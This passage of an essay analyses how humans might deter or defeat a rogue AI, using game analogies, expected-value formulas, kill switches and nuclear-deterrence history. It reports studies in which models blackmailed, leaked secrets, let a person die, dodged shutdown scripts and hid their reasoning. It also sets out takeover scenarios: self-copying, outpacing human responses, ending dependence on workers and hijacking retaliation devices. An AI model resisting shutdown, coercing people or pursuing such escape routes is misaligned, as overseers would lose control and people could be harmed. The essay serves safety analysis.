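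Leela survived by keeping positions closed, which made it hard for its opponents to use their extra material, and by making the games long. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. Xiong said earlier practice against the queen-odds programs had helped him. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock, which suggests that part of its advantage comes from speed.

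A hostile AI would probably have that advantage too, and to a greater degree. Chess players take turns, so however fast Leela calculates, it must wait for its opponent to move. In a real conflict, a fast AI could act many times before people agreed on their first response.

titotal recognises that chess leaves out much of what makes intelligence valuable, including secret information, new technology and the chance to turn people against one another. An AI could also acquire new resources during a conflict, whereas Leela can't get its queen back except by the slow business of promoting a pawn. On the other side, people's advantage could be much larger than a queen if they discovered a rogue AI early. The system might still rely on them for electricity and servers, and titotal points out that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your server farm. Some readers replied that a superintelligence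 would not let people discover it at that stage.

Both points seem right, but for different systems. No amount of skill saves a chess player who has only a king left against a competent opponent, and an AI system confined to one building may be in a similar position once people have decided to switch it off. But the change from Stockfish to Leela shows that people can badly misjudge how large an advantage they need if they test it against a program that has not learned to exploit human mistakes.

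titotal also suggests that people could win with the help of a less intelligent AI that they control, as long as it had far more resources than the rogue one. This is the same hope that Vermeer places in hunter programs with whole data centres behind them.

### What the winners had in common

In most of these cases, the weaker or less skilled side could lose many times and still try again. At rook odds, titotal had about a 2 percent chance of winning each game, which gives about a 64 percent chance of winning at least once in 50 games. If the first defeat had been final, the chance would have stayed at about 2 percent. The KataGo adversary lost games throughout its training without consequence, and Xiong came back after a bad first day. North Vietnam lost a great many lives, but it survived its defeats and learned from them to change its methods.

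A rogue AI may be able to lose a conflict and try again because it can store copies of itself, while people might have to win every time. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90 percent of games against it, but a player with that chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about 35 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving ten such conflicts, people would need about a 99 percent chance of winning each one.

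The winners also benefited from opponents that stayed the same. KataGo did not learn during the attack, and the Marines' sensor had finished its training. Armies can change, but slowly, because, as Arreguín-Toft notes, their equipment and training suit the kind of war they prepared for. An AI system could send new instructions to all its copies as soon as one of them fell for a trick, while its human opponents would be fairly fixed. Leela learned to exploit the mistakes of strong human players, and those players had only limited success in changing how they played.

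Outside help mattered most in Go, where the amateur needed a computer search to find the attack. It seems less essential in war. Arreguín-Toft found that even without foreign support, weaker sides were three times as likely to win when they took a different approach from their opponents, although guerrillas still needed help from the local population. People fighting an AI might need other AI systems to search for its weaknesses, and they would have to be sure those systems were on their side.

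People have the most control over these conditions before a conflict starts. Developers can run a new model in isolation, attack it thousands of times, and start again from the same saved version after each failure. Governments can practise shutdowns until officials know which of their resources they can use within an hour. People would get far fewer attempts against a system that had already escaped, and might get none against a superintelligence.

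## Can an AI be deterred by threats?

People may get only one chance to defeat a hostile AI system, so they would be better off if it never attacked. To deter it, they have to make attacking look worse to the system than staying peaceful. A simple calculation suggests that threatening to punish a failed attack is often the weakest way to do this.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an AI system would win with probability p. Winning would give it a gain of G, failing would cost it a loss of L, and staying peaceful is worth S. On average, an attack is worth pG − (1 − p)L, so a system that picks the option with the higher average value attacks when

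pG − (1 − p)L > S

Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p > (S + L) / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. The system attacks if its chance of winning is above the threshold, so people want the threshold to be as high as possible. The examples below set the value of deletion to zero, so L measures how much worse than deletion a failed attack would be for the system.

| Situation | G | L | S | Threshold |
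|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.47 |
| People double the penalty for failure | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.60 |
| People make peace more valuable | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.67 |
| The system expects deletion even if it stays peaceful | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Deletion is the only penalty | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |

Adding 30 to the value of peace raises the threshold more than adding 50 to the penalty, because the system gets S for certain if it stays peaceful but suffers L only if it attacks and fails. If it has a 90 percent chance of winning, an extra penalty of 50 makes an attack worth only 5 less. Deterring such a system without making peace more valuable to it would take a penalty of 700, seven times as bad as victory is good. At a 99 percent chance of winning, it would take a penalty of 7,900.

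Deletion is also a weaker threat than it seems, because it takes away only the 20 that the system would have had in peace. A system that expects to be deleted anyway, and faces nothing worse, has no reason to hold back, however poor its odds. This is why the assurance that Schelling called for matters so much here.

Denial lowers p, the system's chance of winning. In the starting example, cutting p from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the value of an attack from 40 to 10, which is less than the value of peace. However, the system acts on its own estimate of p, so a hidden defence would not deter it.

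The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that a system goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option. He also considers how much the system dislikes the steps involved, such as lying, which the formula leaves out. If that dislike lowers the value of attacking by 20, the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.60. This reduction applies whether the attack succeeds or fails, so it gives even a system that is sure of winning a reason not to attack.

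A system on known hardware usually has such a low chance of winning, p, that people hardly need threats. A system copied across many machines may have a moderate chance, and the size of the penalty could then decide whether it stays peaceful. A superintelligence might put p at 0.99. If the penalty for losing, L, were 50, it would stay peaceful only if peace were worth at least 98.5 to it, almost as much as the 100 it assigns to victory.

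### Threats against an uncontrolled AI

In the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. They expect that sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect once such an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

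The point about copies and energy seems right, because both raise p and make any penalty harder to impose. The point about incentives is less convincing, because a self-preserving system has something to lose by definition, and a highly capable one should be good at weighing consequences. If it ignored a threat, that would more likely be because the threat was too small or too hard to believe.

Generous and colleagues also warn that AI could make it impossible to say with confidence who carried out an attack, and an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught. If people had only an even chance of tracing a failed attack, the average penalty in the starting example would fall from 50 to 25 and the threshold from 0.47 to 0.36. They mostly recommend that the government prepare by monitoring for rogue AI, studying it on an isolated machine, and having teams and resources ready.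 They also recommend more secrecy, because developers now train AI systems on public discussions of how to detect and counter those systems. Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an adversary the war plans.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, are much more hopeful about threats. They propose a standing ability to destroy a superintelligence wherever it runs. Every device would have security features, physically separate from its main processor, that could delete selected AI systems or all of them. People would know in advance which devices they would have to smash because they could not clean them. AI systems could leave backups in a shelter, so even deleting all of them need not be final.

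This would work mostly by denial, although Wittkotter and Yampolskiy call it deterrence and compare it to criminal punishment. A system that people can delete everywhere has little chance of winning. If p, its chance of winning, fell to 0.1, an attack would be worth at most 10, and the system would prefer a peace worth 20 even if deletion were the only penalty.

The threat would be weaker if any system could restart from the shelter after a failed attack, because an attacker would lose less by failing. It would be stronger if only peaceful systems could restart, because the shelter would make peace more valuable. Deleting every system because one attacked would make peace less valuable, since a peaceful system could lose everything through another's attack. With a 30 percent chance of that happening, peace would be worth 14 instead of 20, and the threshold would fall to 0.43.

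The larger difficulty is that the switches might not work. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume an adversary that can alter any software, steal any encryption key it needs and hide on every kind of device. They rely on simple hardware outside its reach and encryption it could not break. People would have to install this hardware on billions of devices, and a hostile system that expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.1 would have good reason to attack before they finished.

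They also suggest dead-man switches, which would start the deletion automatically if no humans were left. This differs from ordinary punishment because it would harm the system even after it had won.

### An AI that needs people

Dependence on human labour can make victory worth less to an AI system than peace, even without any switch. People build, power, cool and repair the machines that AI systems run on. A system that killed everyone would soon lose most of its electricity, and it could not replace its chips as they failed. Suppose lasting control of the world is worth 100 to the system, a few weeks of control 15, and peace 20. The system would then do better to keep the peace than to kill the workforce, even if it were certain to win.

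Mutual dependence has two advantages over a threat. It works without anyone deciding to retaliate, so the system gains nothing if people lose their nerve. People also don't have to work out who attacked, because the power fails whoever is responsible.

But a system's dependence on people protects their lives better than their freedom. It could pay, deceive or threaten the workers it needed, and it would not need everyone. It would need the roughly 378,000 workers in US electricity supply, as well as people to make chips and spare parts, but together they might be only a small fraction of humanity. Dependence also would not restrain a system that could reach its goal before the power failed, or one that wrongly believed it could manage without people.

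Robots could end this dependence. They would eventually have to run power stations, repair data centres, make chips and obtain the materials for all of it, but they could start with only some of these jobs. If a tenth of a system's chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years, and a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might need little labour in the meantime. An AI could use that time to build the factories it lacked, so it might be able to do without people well before robots could do every human job.

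It is hard to say when this might happen. Generous and colleagues accept that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, but they give no date. Forecasts of when AI will match people at mental work do not answer the question, because self-sufficiency also takes a huge amount of physical work.

A rough calculation shows how much the speed of robot production matters. Suppose there were 10,000 robots that could each do the job of a power worker. If their number doubled every year, they would outnumber the US electricity workforce in a little over five years. This would take less than three years if the number doubled every six months, and more than ten if it doubled every two years. The starting number is invented, and electricity is only one of the things an AI needs. Still, if production grew this fast, a country with very few capable robots might have only a few years of protection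 left.

People could prolong that protection by keeping essential steps in power stations and chip factories manual, and by limiting AI control of robot production. But companies would have a strong incentive to automate those steps, because machines that run without staff are cheaper.

### How models respond to replacement

Experiments on current models can show whether they respond to threats at all. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the source of the blackmail results mentioned earlier. As the legal scholar Peter Salib describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), Anthropic had 16 leading models manage a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

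Models from five companies tried to blackmail Kyle in 79 to 96 percent of runs. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the models cancelled the call to the emergency services about 60 percent of the time on average. In control runs with no threat of replacement, the models never attempted blackmail and leaked confidential information once.

These rates do not predict what models would do at work. Anthropic built the scenarios so that a model had few choices besides accepting replacement or harming someone, and some of the emails suggested that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. The models may also have recognised the test as fiction. Salib argues that this is not reassuring, because models misbehaved less when they suspected a test. That is fair for the blackmail, but nobody knows how a model would act if it were certain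 that a real person was suffocating.

The formula explains much of the result. The model expected to be deleted if it did nothing, so peace was worth almost nothing to it, and it faced no obvious penalty for trying blackmail. When S and L are both near zero, even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. The experiment is evidence that models can act against people who leave them nothing to lose, but it did not test whether a penalty would have stopped the model.

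Some of the misconduct did not depend on a threat. In another scenario, models leaked company secrets to a competitor because the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, although Anthropic had made clear that they would not be replaced for refusing. Leak rates ranged from 4 to 100 percent. Promising such a system its survival would not be enough to prevent this kind of misconduct.

Tests of shutdown give more mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to solve maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent for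 o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these results. The tests used only one kind of task, which was harmless, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Even Grok 4 resisted only 2 percent of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over all other instructions. That figure conflicts with *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), which reports that Grok 4 resisted about 90 percent of the time despite a strengthened instruction.

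Evidence also conflicts on how models respond to permanent shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that they resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. The formula predicts this if permanent shutdown lowers the value of complying. But Thorstad describes a Google DeepMind test in which resistance disappeared when models learned that a more capable system would replace them. Perhaps they complied because they now had a reason for the shutdown, which would mean they were not weighing only their own survival.

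*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, tested a milder threat. Ten models earned points by choosing internet memes to post, some of which were abusive or false. When models had to reach a target to keep participating, the share of harmful memes they chose rose by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's share rose from 39 to 61 percent. The increase appeared in the first round, before the models had any losses, and the elimination rule had a larger effect than the rewards or the threatening language.

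The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have been trying hard to win the game for whoever was playing it. Another version of the experiment suggests the second explanation, because three of the models chose harmful memes even more often when they were advising a client than when they were playing for themselves. In either case, threatening to remove poor performers gave the models a reason to break rules.

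### Do penalties deter current models?

In *MemeEconomy*, moderators removed some of the harmful posts, but the models kept choosing harmful memes at high rates afterwards. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the penalty did not deter the models. It may have been too small. Harmful memes usually earned the most points when posted to a sympathetic community, and moderators removed only 30 percent of them.

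In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested penalties more directly. They set up 12 models as purchasing assistants for a company and told them about an environmental rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what they said about fines.

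Small fines often made the models less obedient. When the rule was a plain command, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model complied only 34 percent of the time. With a likely fine of $7,200, it again complied every time.

The fine explains the drop because it replaced a prohibition with a low price for breaking the rule. If "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance, the fine costs $480 on average, while breaking the rule saves $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

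Other models obeyed regardless of the size of the fine, so they seemed to treat the rule as binding in itself. Some of the models that did weigh costs complied much more often after learning that another company had been fined. Compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, rose from 8 to 92 percent. These results suggest that models can be sensitive to the size and likelihood of a penalty, and that a weak threat may be less effective than a firm rule with no threat. But the company, not the model, would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows how models handle their employer's risks. They might respond differently to threats against themselves.

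*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied penalties in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. Human players contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round when they could pay to punish one another. AI players contributed slightly less with punishment available, partly because they tended to punish those who contributed more, which gave nobody an incentive to be generous. The result therefore reflects who was punished at least as much as whether punishment can work.

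A model's answer about what would deter it might be useless, because the model may not behave as it says it would. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas, then cheated in 86 percent of coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Developers who test threats on an isolated copy of a rogue system would therefore have to put the copy in a realistic situation and watch what it did.

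Punishment can also teach a system to hide what it is doing. In *Deviant Machines*, the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. If a system learns to avoid detection rather than the offence, people punish it less often and lose their warning of an attack.

Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. They found that agents typically met an obstacle on the permitted route to a goal, then used another route that happened to be open, such as a leaked password. The theories of crime that best fit these incidents concern opportunities, supervision and blocked goals. Removing the leaked password would have been more useful than threatening the agents with a penalty for using it.

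### The case against punishing AI systems

Carlsmith opposes threatening AI systems with punishment, even where it might work. He defines punishment as something done mainly because the AI does not want it, in the hope of influencing its choices. Retraining or switching off a dangerous system to make it safe would not count as punishment, even if the system objected. This matches the formula's distinction between deletion and a penalty worse than deletion. If deletion did not deter a system, people would have to look for something it would hate more.

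Carlsmith's moral objection is that AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. People would create these beings, control their motives and options, and then threaten to hurt them, perhaps without letting them refuse to take part. Carlsmith thinks punishment of AI systems should at least meet the standards people accept for human offenders, which require it to be limited, humane, and proportionate to what the offender did and understood. He doubts that even those standards are high enough.

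Carlsmith's practical objection to threatening AI systems applies whether or not they can suffer. A threat commits one side to making things worse for the other, even when doing so no longer serves any purpose. He thinks conflicts in which powerful agents make and carry out such threats are basically the worst way the future could go. If people started threatening AI systems, they would set an example for systems that might one day be much stronger than they are. A system might also refuse on principle to give in to threats, and people would then have to carry them out or admit they were bluffing.

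The strongest reply is that threats can use fewer resources than rewards, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, while a reward that works has to be delivered. Human societies also use both threats and rewards, and some legal scholars have argued for deterrent measures against harm by autonomous AI. Carlsmith accepts that the game theory is complicated. But the formula supports his caution, because the penalties that would deter a strong system are enormous, and people would have to be willing to impose them whenever deterrence failed.

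### Rewarding cooperation instead

Carlsmith's alternative is to improve the system's best peaceful option. An AI company could give a system some safe computing power for its own projects, let it refuse certain work, or save its weights so that people could reward it later. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would also make peace more valuable to the system. They can help even if every system gets them, because a system that overthrew the legal order would lose their protection.

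People who don't know what a system wants can still offer it things that are useful for many goals, such as computing power or greater freedom. They could also promise to study its motives with better tools later and choose the reward then. They must make sure the reward doesn't help the system attack. In the starting example, a reward that adds 30 to the value of peace but also raises the system's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 would backfire, because an attack would then be worth 55 and peace only 50.

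Some rewards can be reserved for systems that cooperate. For example, a company could offer to pay a system for admitting that it had deliberately done badly on a test. The system could prove the admission was true by doing the task properly. Such an offer would be especially valuable early on, when people are still trying to find out which systems are working against them.

A promised reward is worth less to a system that doubts it will receive it. If a reward worth 50 is all the system gets from peace, and it sees a 60 percent chance of receiving it, S is 30 and the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.53. Models have good reason for doubt because companies often deceive them in tests, including with false offers. As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic failed to keep one offer it made to a model in return for the model revealing its true goal. He suggests that companies build a record of honesty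 and set aside a channel that nobody uses to lie to AI systems.

How large a reward must be depends on how quickly the system's wants are satisfied. Suppose people offer the system 1 percent of the world's computing power, and it values controlling all of that power at 100. A system that gets most of what it wants from a small share might value the offer at 90, which raises the threshold to 0.93. A system that values every unit equally would value the offer at 1, and the threshold would be only 0.34. The second system is more dangerous, and people could secure its cooperation only by giving away a large part of the world. Other rogue systems might also make competing offers for its help.

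Carlsmith is most optimistic about rewarding systems that cannot yet seize power. These systems have more reason to accept an offer, and their work could help people understand and control the motives of stronger successors. A superintelligence that expected to win could take computing power without waiting to be offered it as a reward.

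## Would a threat of mutual ruin be believed?

If an AI system expects to win a conflict and has little use for rewards, people could still threaten to destroy something that both sides need. They might announce that if it attacked a city, they would wreck the electricity grids that both depend on. But wrecking the grids after an attack would not bring the city back, and it could cause a famine. A system that understood this might attack anyway, because it would expect people not to carry out the threat.

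Nuclear deterrence has the same problem, because a government whose cities have already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the enemy's. Schelling spent much of his career on this problem, and his solutions all require the threatening side to give up some control over what happens next.

### Ways to make the threat believable

One way to make the threat believable is to give up the ability to back down. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) quotes Schelling's definition of a commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, where the other can see it, should win, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. People could try something similar by setting up a grid shutdown that nobody can cancel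 after an attack.

People threatening mutual ruin could also hand the decision to somebody who would not hesitate, such as officers with fixed orders. Or they could arrange things so that an attack would make people want to retaliate. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) use this idea in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* to explain why some states station small groups of advisers in allied countries. The advisers could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make their own country much more willing to fight.

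Schelling's third method is to leave something to chance. He imagined two climbers who share a rope near the edge of a cliff. One of them can't credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too, but he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a shared risk so that the other side backs down first. People might try this against an AI system by disconnecting half of a country's grid to deprive it of power. Engineers might keep the other half running, or the whole grid might collapse. Since nobody would have to order the collapse, the AI could not rely on people losing their nerve at the last moment.

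### How much risk would make an AI back down?

Suppose a side gains G if it defies a threat and nothing goes wrong, and loses D if the disaster happens, both compared with backing down. If the chance of disaster is r, defiance is worth (1 − r)G − rD on average. The side does better to back down when this is less than zero, which means

r > G / (G + D)

An AI system that needs the grid as much as people do might have G = 10 and D = 90. Any risk above 10 percent should make it back down. If the system has safe copies on machines with their own power supply, D might be only 10, and the risk would have to exceed 50 percent. If the system is self-sufficient and D is only 1, the risk would have to exceed 91 percent.

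People run the same risk and would suffer the full loss. If they also have G = 10 and D = 90, they should give up once the risk passes 10 percent, long before a system with safe copies would, so the system would only have to wait.

People can accept a much higher risk of disaster when backing down would also be terrible, because D measures only how much worse the disaster would be than backing down. If backing down meant extinction, a wrecked grid would be no worse, so D would be zero and people would have no reason to back down at any level of risk. Their threat is therefore most believable when meeting the system's demands would be at least as bad as the disaster.

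A patient system could use the salami tactics Schelling described, taking so little each time that no single loss seems worth a disaster. If people lose 1 unit at each step and would lose 90 in the disaster, they should accept a step when resisting it carries more than about a 1 percent risk of disaster. After 90 steps, they would have lost as much as in the disaster.

Risk also builds up during a standoff. If the grid has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each day, the total risk passes 10 percent on the sixth day and 50 percent on the thirty-fifth. People who had planned to stop at 10 percent might find it hard to do so, because having survived that long, they would face only a 2 percent risk by waiting one more day. They could end up taking a far greater risk than they would have accepted at the start.

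All this assumes that both sides agree on the size of the risk. An AI system that had studied the grid closely might know that the danger was smaller than people claimed, or might be able to reduce it. The threat would then have less effect on the system, though it would still frighten people who believed their own estimate.

### Retaliation without a decision

The Soviet Union came close to automatic retaliation with Perimeter, a system it put into service in 1985. As the journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009), the system was meant to ensure a nuclear response even if a strike killed the country's leaders. The leaders could activate it in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the military command and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions. If both had happened, the crew could launch command rockets, which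 would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because the crew could in principle refuse to launch the rockets.

A system like this can make a crisis safer, because leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch their missiles at the first warning and can wait to see whether the warning is genuine. But the Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, and a device cannot deter an adversary that doesn't know about it. McDermott and colleagues make this point about the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a secret doomsday machine fails to prevent an attack.

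The most obvious danger is a false alarm. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. This error alone would not have set off Perimeter, which also needed evidence of nuclear explosions on the ground.

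An attack by an AI system might leave no such clear evidence. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and the chance of a false alarm is one in a hundred. Even if the device never missed a real attack, about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 39 percent. If the device were automatic, a single false alarm could ruin the country.

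As with a kill switch, the adversary might also take control of the device. Perimeter's designers expected an enemy to attack from outside, but a rogue AI might already be inside the networks that carried the device's signals. It could block the trigger, or threaten to set the device off unless people obeyed. A self-sufficient system might even set it off, since the device would do more damage to people than to the system. A human crew could check the evidence themselves, but the system could try to deceive them. Retaliation would also be less certain, because the crew could refuse.

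Building the device could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish conflicts like chicken, where a show of toughness can make the other side back down, from conflicts in which both sides attack out of fear. In the second kind, toughness makes war more likely.

Most of these dangers would be smaller if the device harmed only the AI. The dead-man switches that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose would delete AI systems but leave the power on, so people could survive a false alarm and restore the deleted systems from backups. People would also have less reason to hesitate, which would make the threat easier to believe. They need to threaten their own ruin only if they have no such switch, or if the AI has copies the switch cannot reach.

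### Would people really accept ruin?

McDermott and colleagues think the desire for revenge already makes a ruinous threat believable. Someone who retaliates in a measured way tries to match the harm done and may be thinking about the future, but someone who wants revenge expects to enjoy striking back and may not care what they lose by it. McDermott and colleagues argue that this desire evolved partly because it deters attackers, and that it deters best when people want revenge for its own sake, because someone who stops to calculate whether revenge is worthwhile is easier to exploit.

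On this view, nuclear deterrence works because everyone recognises the urge and expects others to act on it. The view also explains why some threats fail. President Obama drew a "red line" on chemical weapons in Syria, but the Syrian government faced no consequences when it crossed it. McDermott and colleagues suggest that such threats lack credibility when the act they are meant to deter poses no real danger to the identity or welfare of those making the threat.

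The argument is plausible, but no leader has ever had to decide whether to retaliate after losing a country to a nuclear attack. The absence of nuclear war could have other causes, such as caution or luck. Revenge may also be less tempting against an AI system, because people want the offender to suffer and may doubt that software can. Carrying out the threat against an AI could also mean starving one's own surviving neighbours, whereas a nuclear counterattack mostly kills people in another country.

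In experiments, people give up money to punish unfair treatment, although the stakes are much smaller than mutual ruin. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Players often reject offers of less than about a fifth of the total, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. A player who rejects $20 out of $100 gives up that $20 to deny the other player $80.

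Higher stakes make this behaviour less common. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums of up to 20,000 rupees, worth several months of local wages. Rejections became rarer as the sums grew, and almost disappeared at the highest stakes, where refusing even a small share out of anger meant giving up a lot of money.

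This weakens the case for relying on spite to make a threat of ruin believable. An AI system that took control of most of the world's resources could offer people a small share that still let them live comfortably, and many might accept it, however unfair it was. The game also lets the second player destroy all the money, whereas people facing a self-sufficient AI might be able to destroy only their own share.

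The best evidence that some people accept enormous losses comes from research on what the anthropologist Scott Atran calls devoted actors, people who will fight for a sacred value whatever they stand to lose materially. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something they might hold sacred, such as land. Among those who did hold it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, such as an apology, reduced their opposition.

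Atran and his colleagues later studied fighters on the front line against Islamic State in Iraq. The fighters most willing to make great sacrifices were committed to sacred values and identified completely with a group that shared them. All of them had already gone to war, so their answers are little evidence of how a whole population would behave. Government officials don't resemble these fighters much either, since officials answer to millions of people who mostly want to live.

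A government could make a threat of ruin much easier to believe, even without the whole population's support, by giving control of the device to a few devoted people. But they might use it too early, or refuse a settlement that everybody else wanted.

### The madman theory

A side that is not devoted to anything could still pretend to be irrational. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist, described this tactic in his 1959 lecture *The Political Uses of Madness*. If a war would be disastrous, an opponent may give in to someone who seems even 1 percent likely to start it. The brinkmanship formula gives the same result. If defiance gains 1 and war loses 99, any risk of war above 1 percent is enough to deter defiance. Ellsberg later said he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's enemies might behave.

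Richard Nixon told his aide Bob Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to think him mad enough to do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. His confidence came partly from having been vice president to Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that his own nuclear threats had helped to end the Korean War, as the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023) recounts. State Department staff looked into Eisenhower's claim in 1965 and found no documents showing such a specific threat, only signals that might have been understood as one.

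In the spring of 1969, the US Navy practised laying mines so that North Vietnam would think Nixon was about to block its ports, but this did not frighten its leaders into concessions. In October Nixon dropped a plan to mine and bomb the North, partly because he feared the reaction of anti-war protesters, and ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead. The alert lasted from 13 to 30 October and involved bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines. American ships also followed Soviet merchant ships heading for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong. According to the National Security Archive, the aim was to push Soviet leaders to put pressure on North Vietnam.

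The alert had no visible effect. The Soviets showed no concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, and it is unclear whether they were unmoved, had too little influence over North Vietnam, or failed to notice. Nixon's own officials also struggled to interpret it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that nobody told even the country's most senior military officer what the alert was for. State Department historians with full access to the classified records could not explain it definitively.

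Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, conclude that Nixon's alert was dangerous as well as ineffective. They found that some commanders fought or ignored his orders, while others carried them out more vigorously in ways that suited their own organisations, so many details of the alert reflected the commanders' interests as much as Nixon's strategy. An AI system watching a human government would face the same confusion and might respond to something no leader had intended.

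A single failure cannot settle whether the madman theory works, partly because people use "mad" for very different kinds of behaviour. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) distinguishes leaders who calculate rationally but have extreme preferences from leaders who sometimes don't weigh consequences at all. Either kind can be limited to particular issues or provocations, or affect everything the leader does.

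McManus argues that extreme preferences help a leader most when they concern a single issue. In 1938, British officials thought that Hitler would accept a terrible war to gain the German-speaking Sudetenland. They also hoped that he would be satisfied once he had it, so giving way seemed to offer peace. A leader who loses his temper only when provoked may also get results, though opponents are less sure what he will do. General madness harms a leader's position, because opponents don't become safer by giving in to him.

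Suppose a leader will attack with a probability of 30 percent if an opponent defies him and 5 percent if it complies. Compliance then reduces the risk by 25 percentage points. If the leader becomes so erratic that these probabilities rise to 50 and 45 percent, he is more frightening, but compliance reduces the risk by only 5 points. The opponent has less reason to obey him and more reason to get rid of him. An AI system would be in the opponent's position if it thought people might panic and delete it however well it behaved.

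In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) also tested the theory on a large number of cases, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and comparing them with records of military disputes. After a 2020 correction to the data, McManus still found that a reputation for madness made other states more likely to start disputes with a leader. When leaders with a strong reputation for madness started a dispute, their opponents were more likely to fight back. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help if the leader's country had less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military strength.

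The exception might interest people facing a stronger AI, but the evidence for it is thin. The crisis results come from 759 disputes, and leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of them. A few leaders also strongly influence the results. Of the 20 pairings that most affected the findings on deterrence, 12 involved Saddam Hussein. Another study, Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius*, is somewhat more favourable to the theory. In five survey experiments, apparent madness gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign opponents but significantly reduced their support at home.

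Anyone using these findings against an AI would do best to appear extreme about one clearly defined act, such as an attack on the food supply, and entirely reliable about everything else. They would also have to convince the AI that both impressions were true. Nixon could not be sure that the Soviets had even noticed his signal, and an AI might have read the published history of his bluff.

### Refusing to give in

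A believable threat can still fail if the other side has decided never to yield to threats. Suppose an AI system would lose 10 by yielding and 90 in the disaster. Once it faces a threat that it believes, it should yield. But a system known for yielding will receive more threats, and if it receives one on every possible occasion, it will lose 10 each time. If it never yields, most opponents have little reason to threaten it, because they would gain nothing and might have to cause a disaster that harmed them too. Refusing is then the better policy as long as fewer than one occasion in nine ends in disaster.

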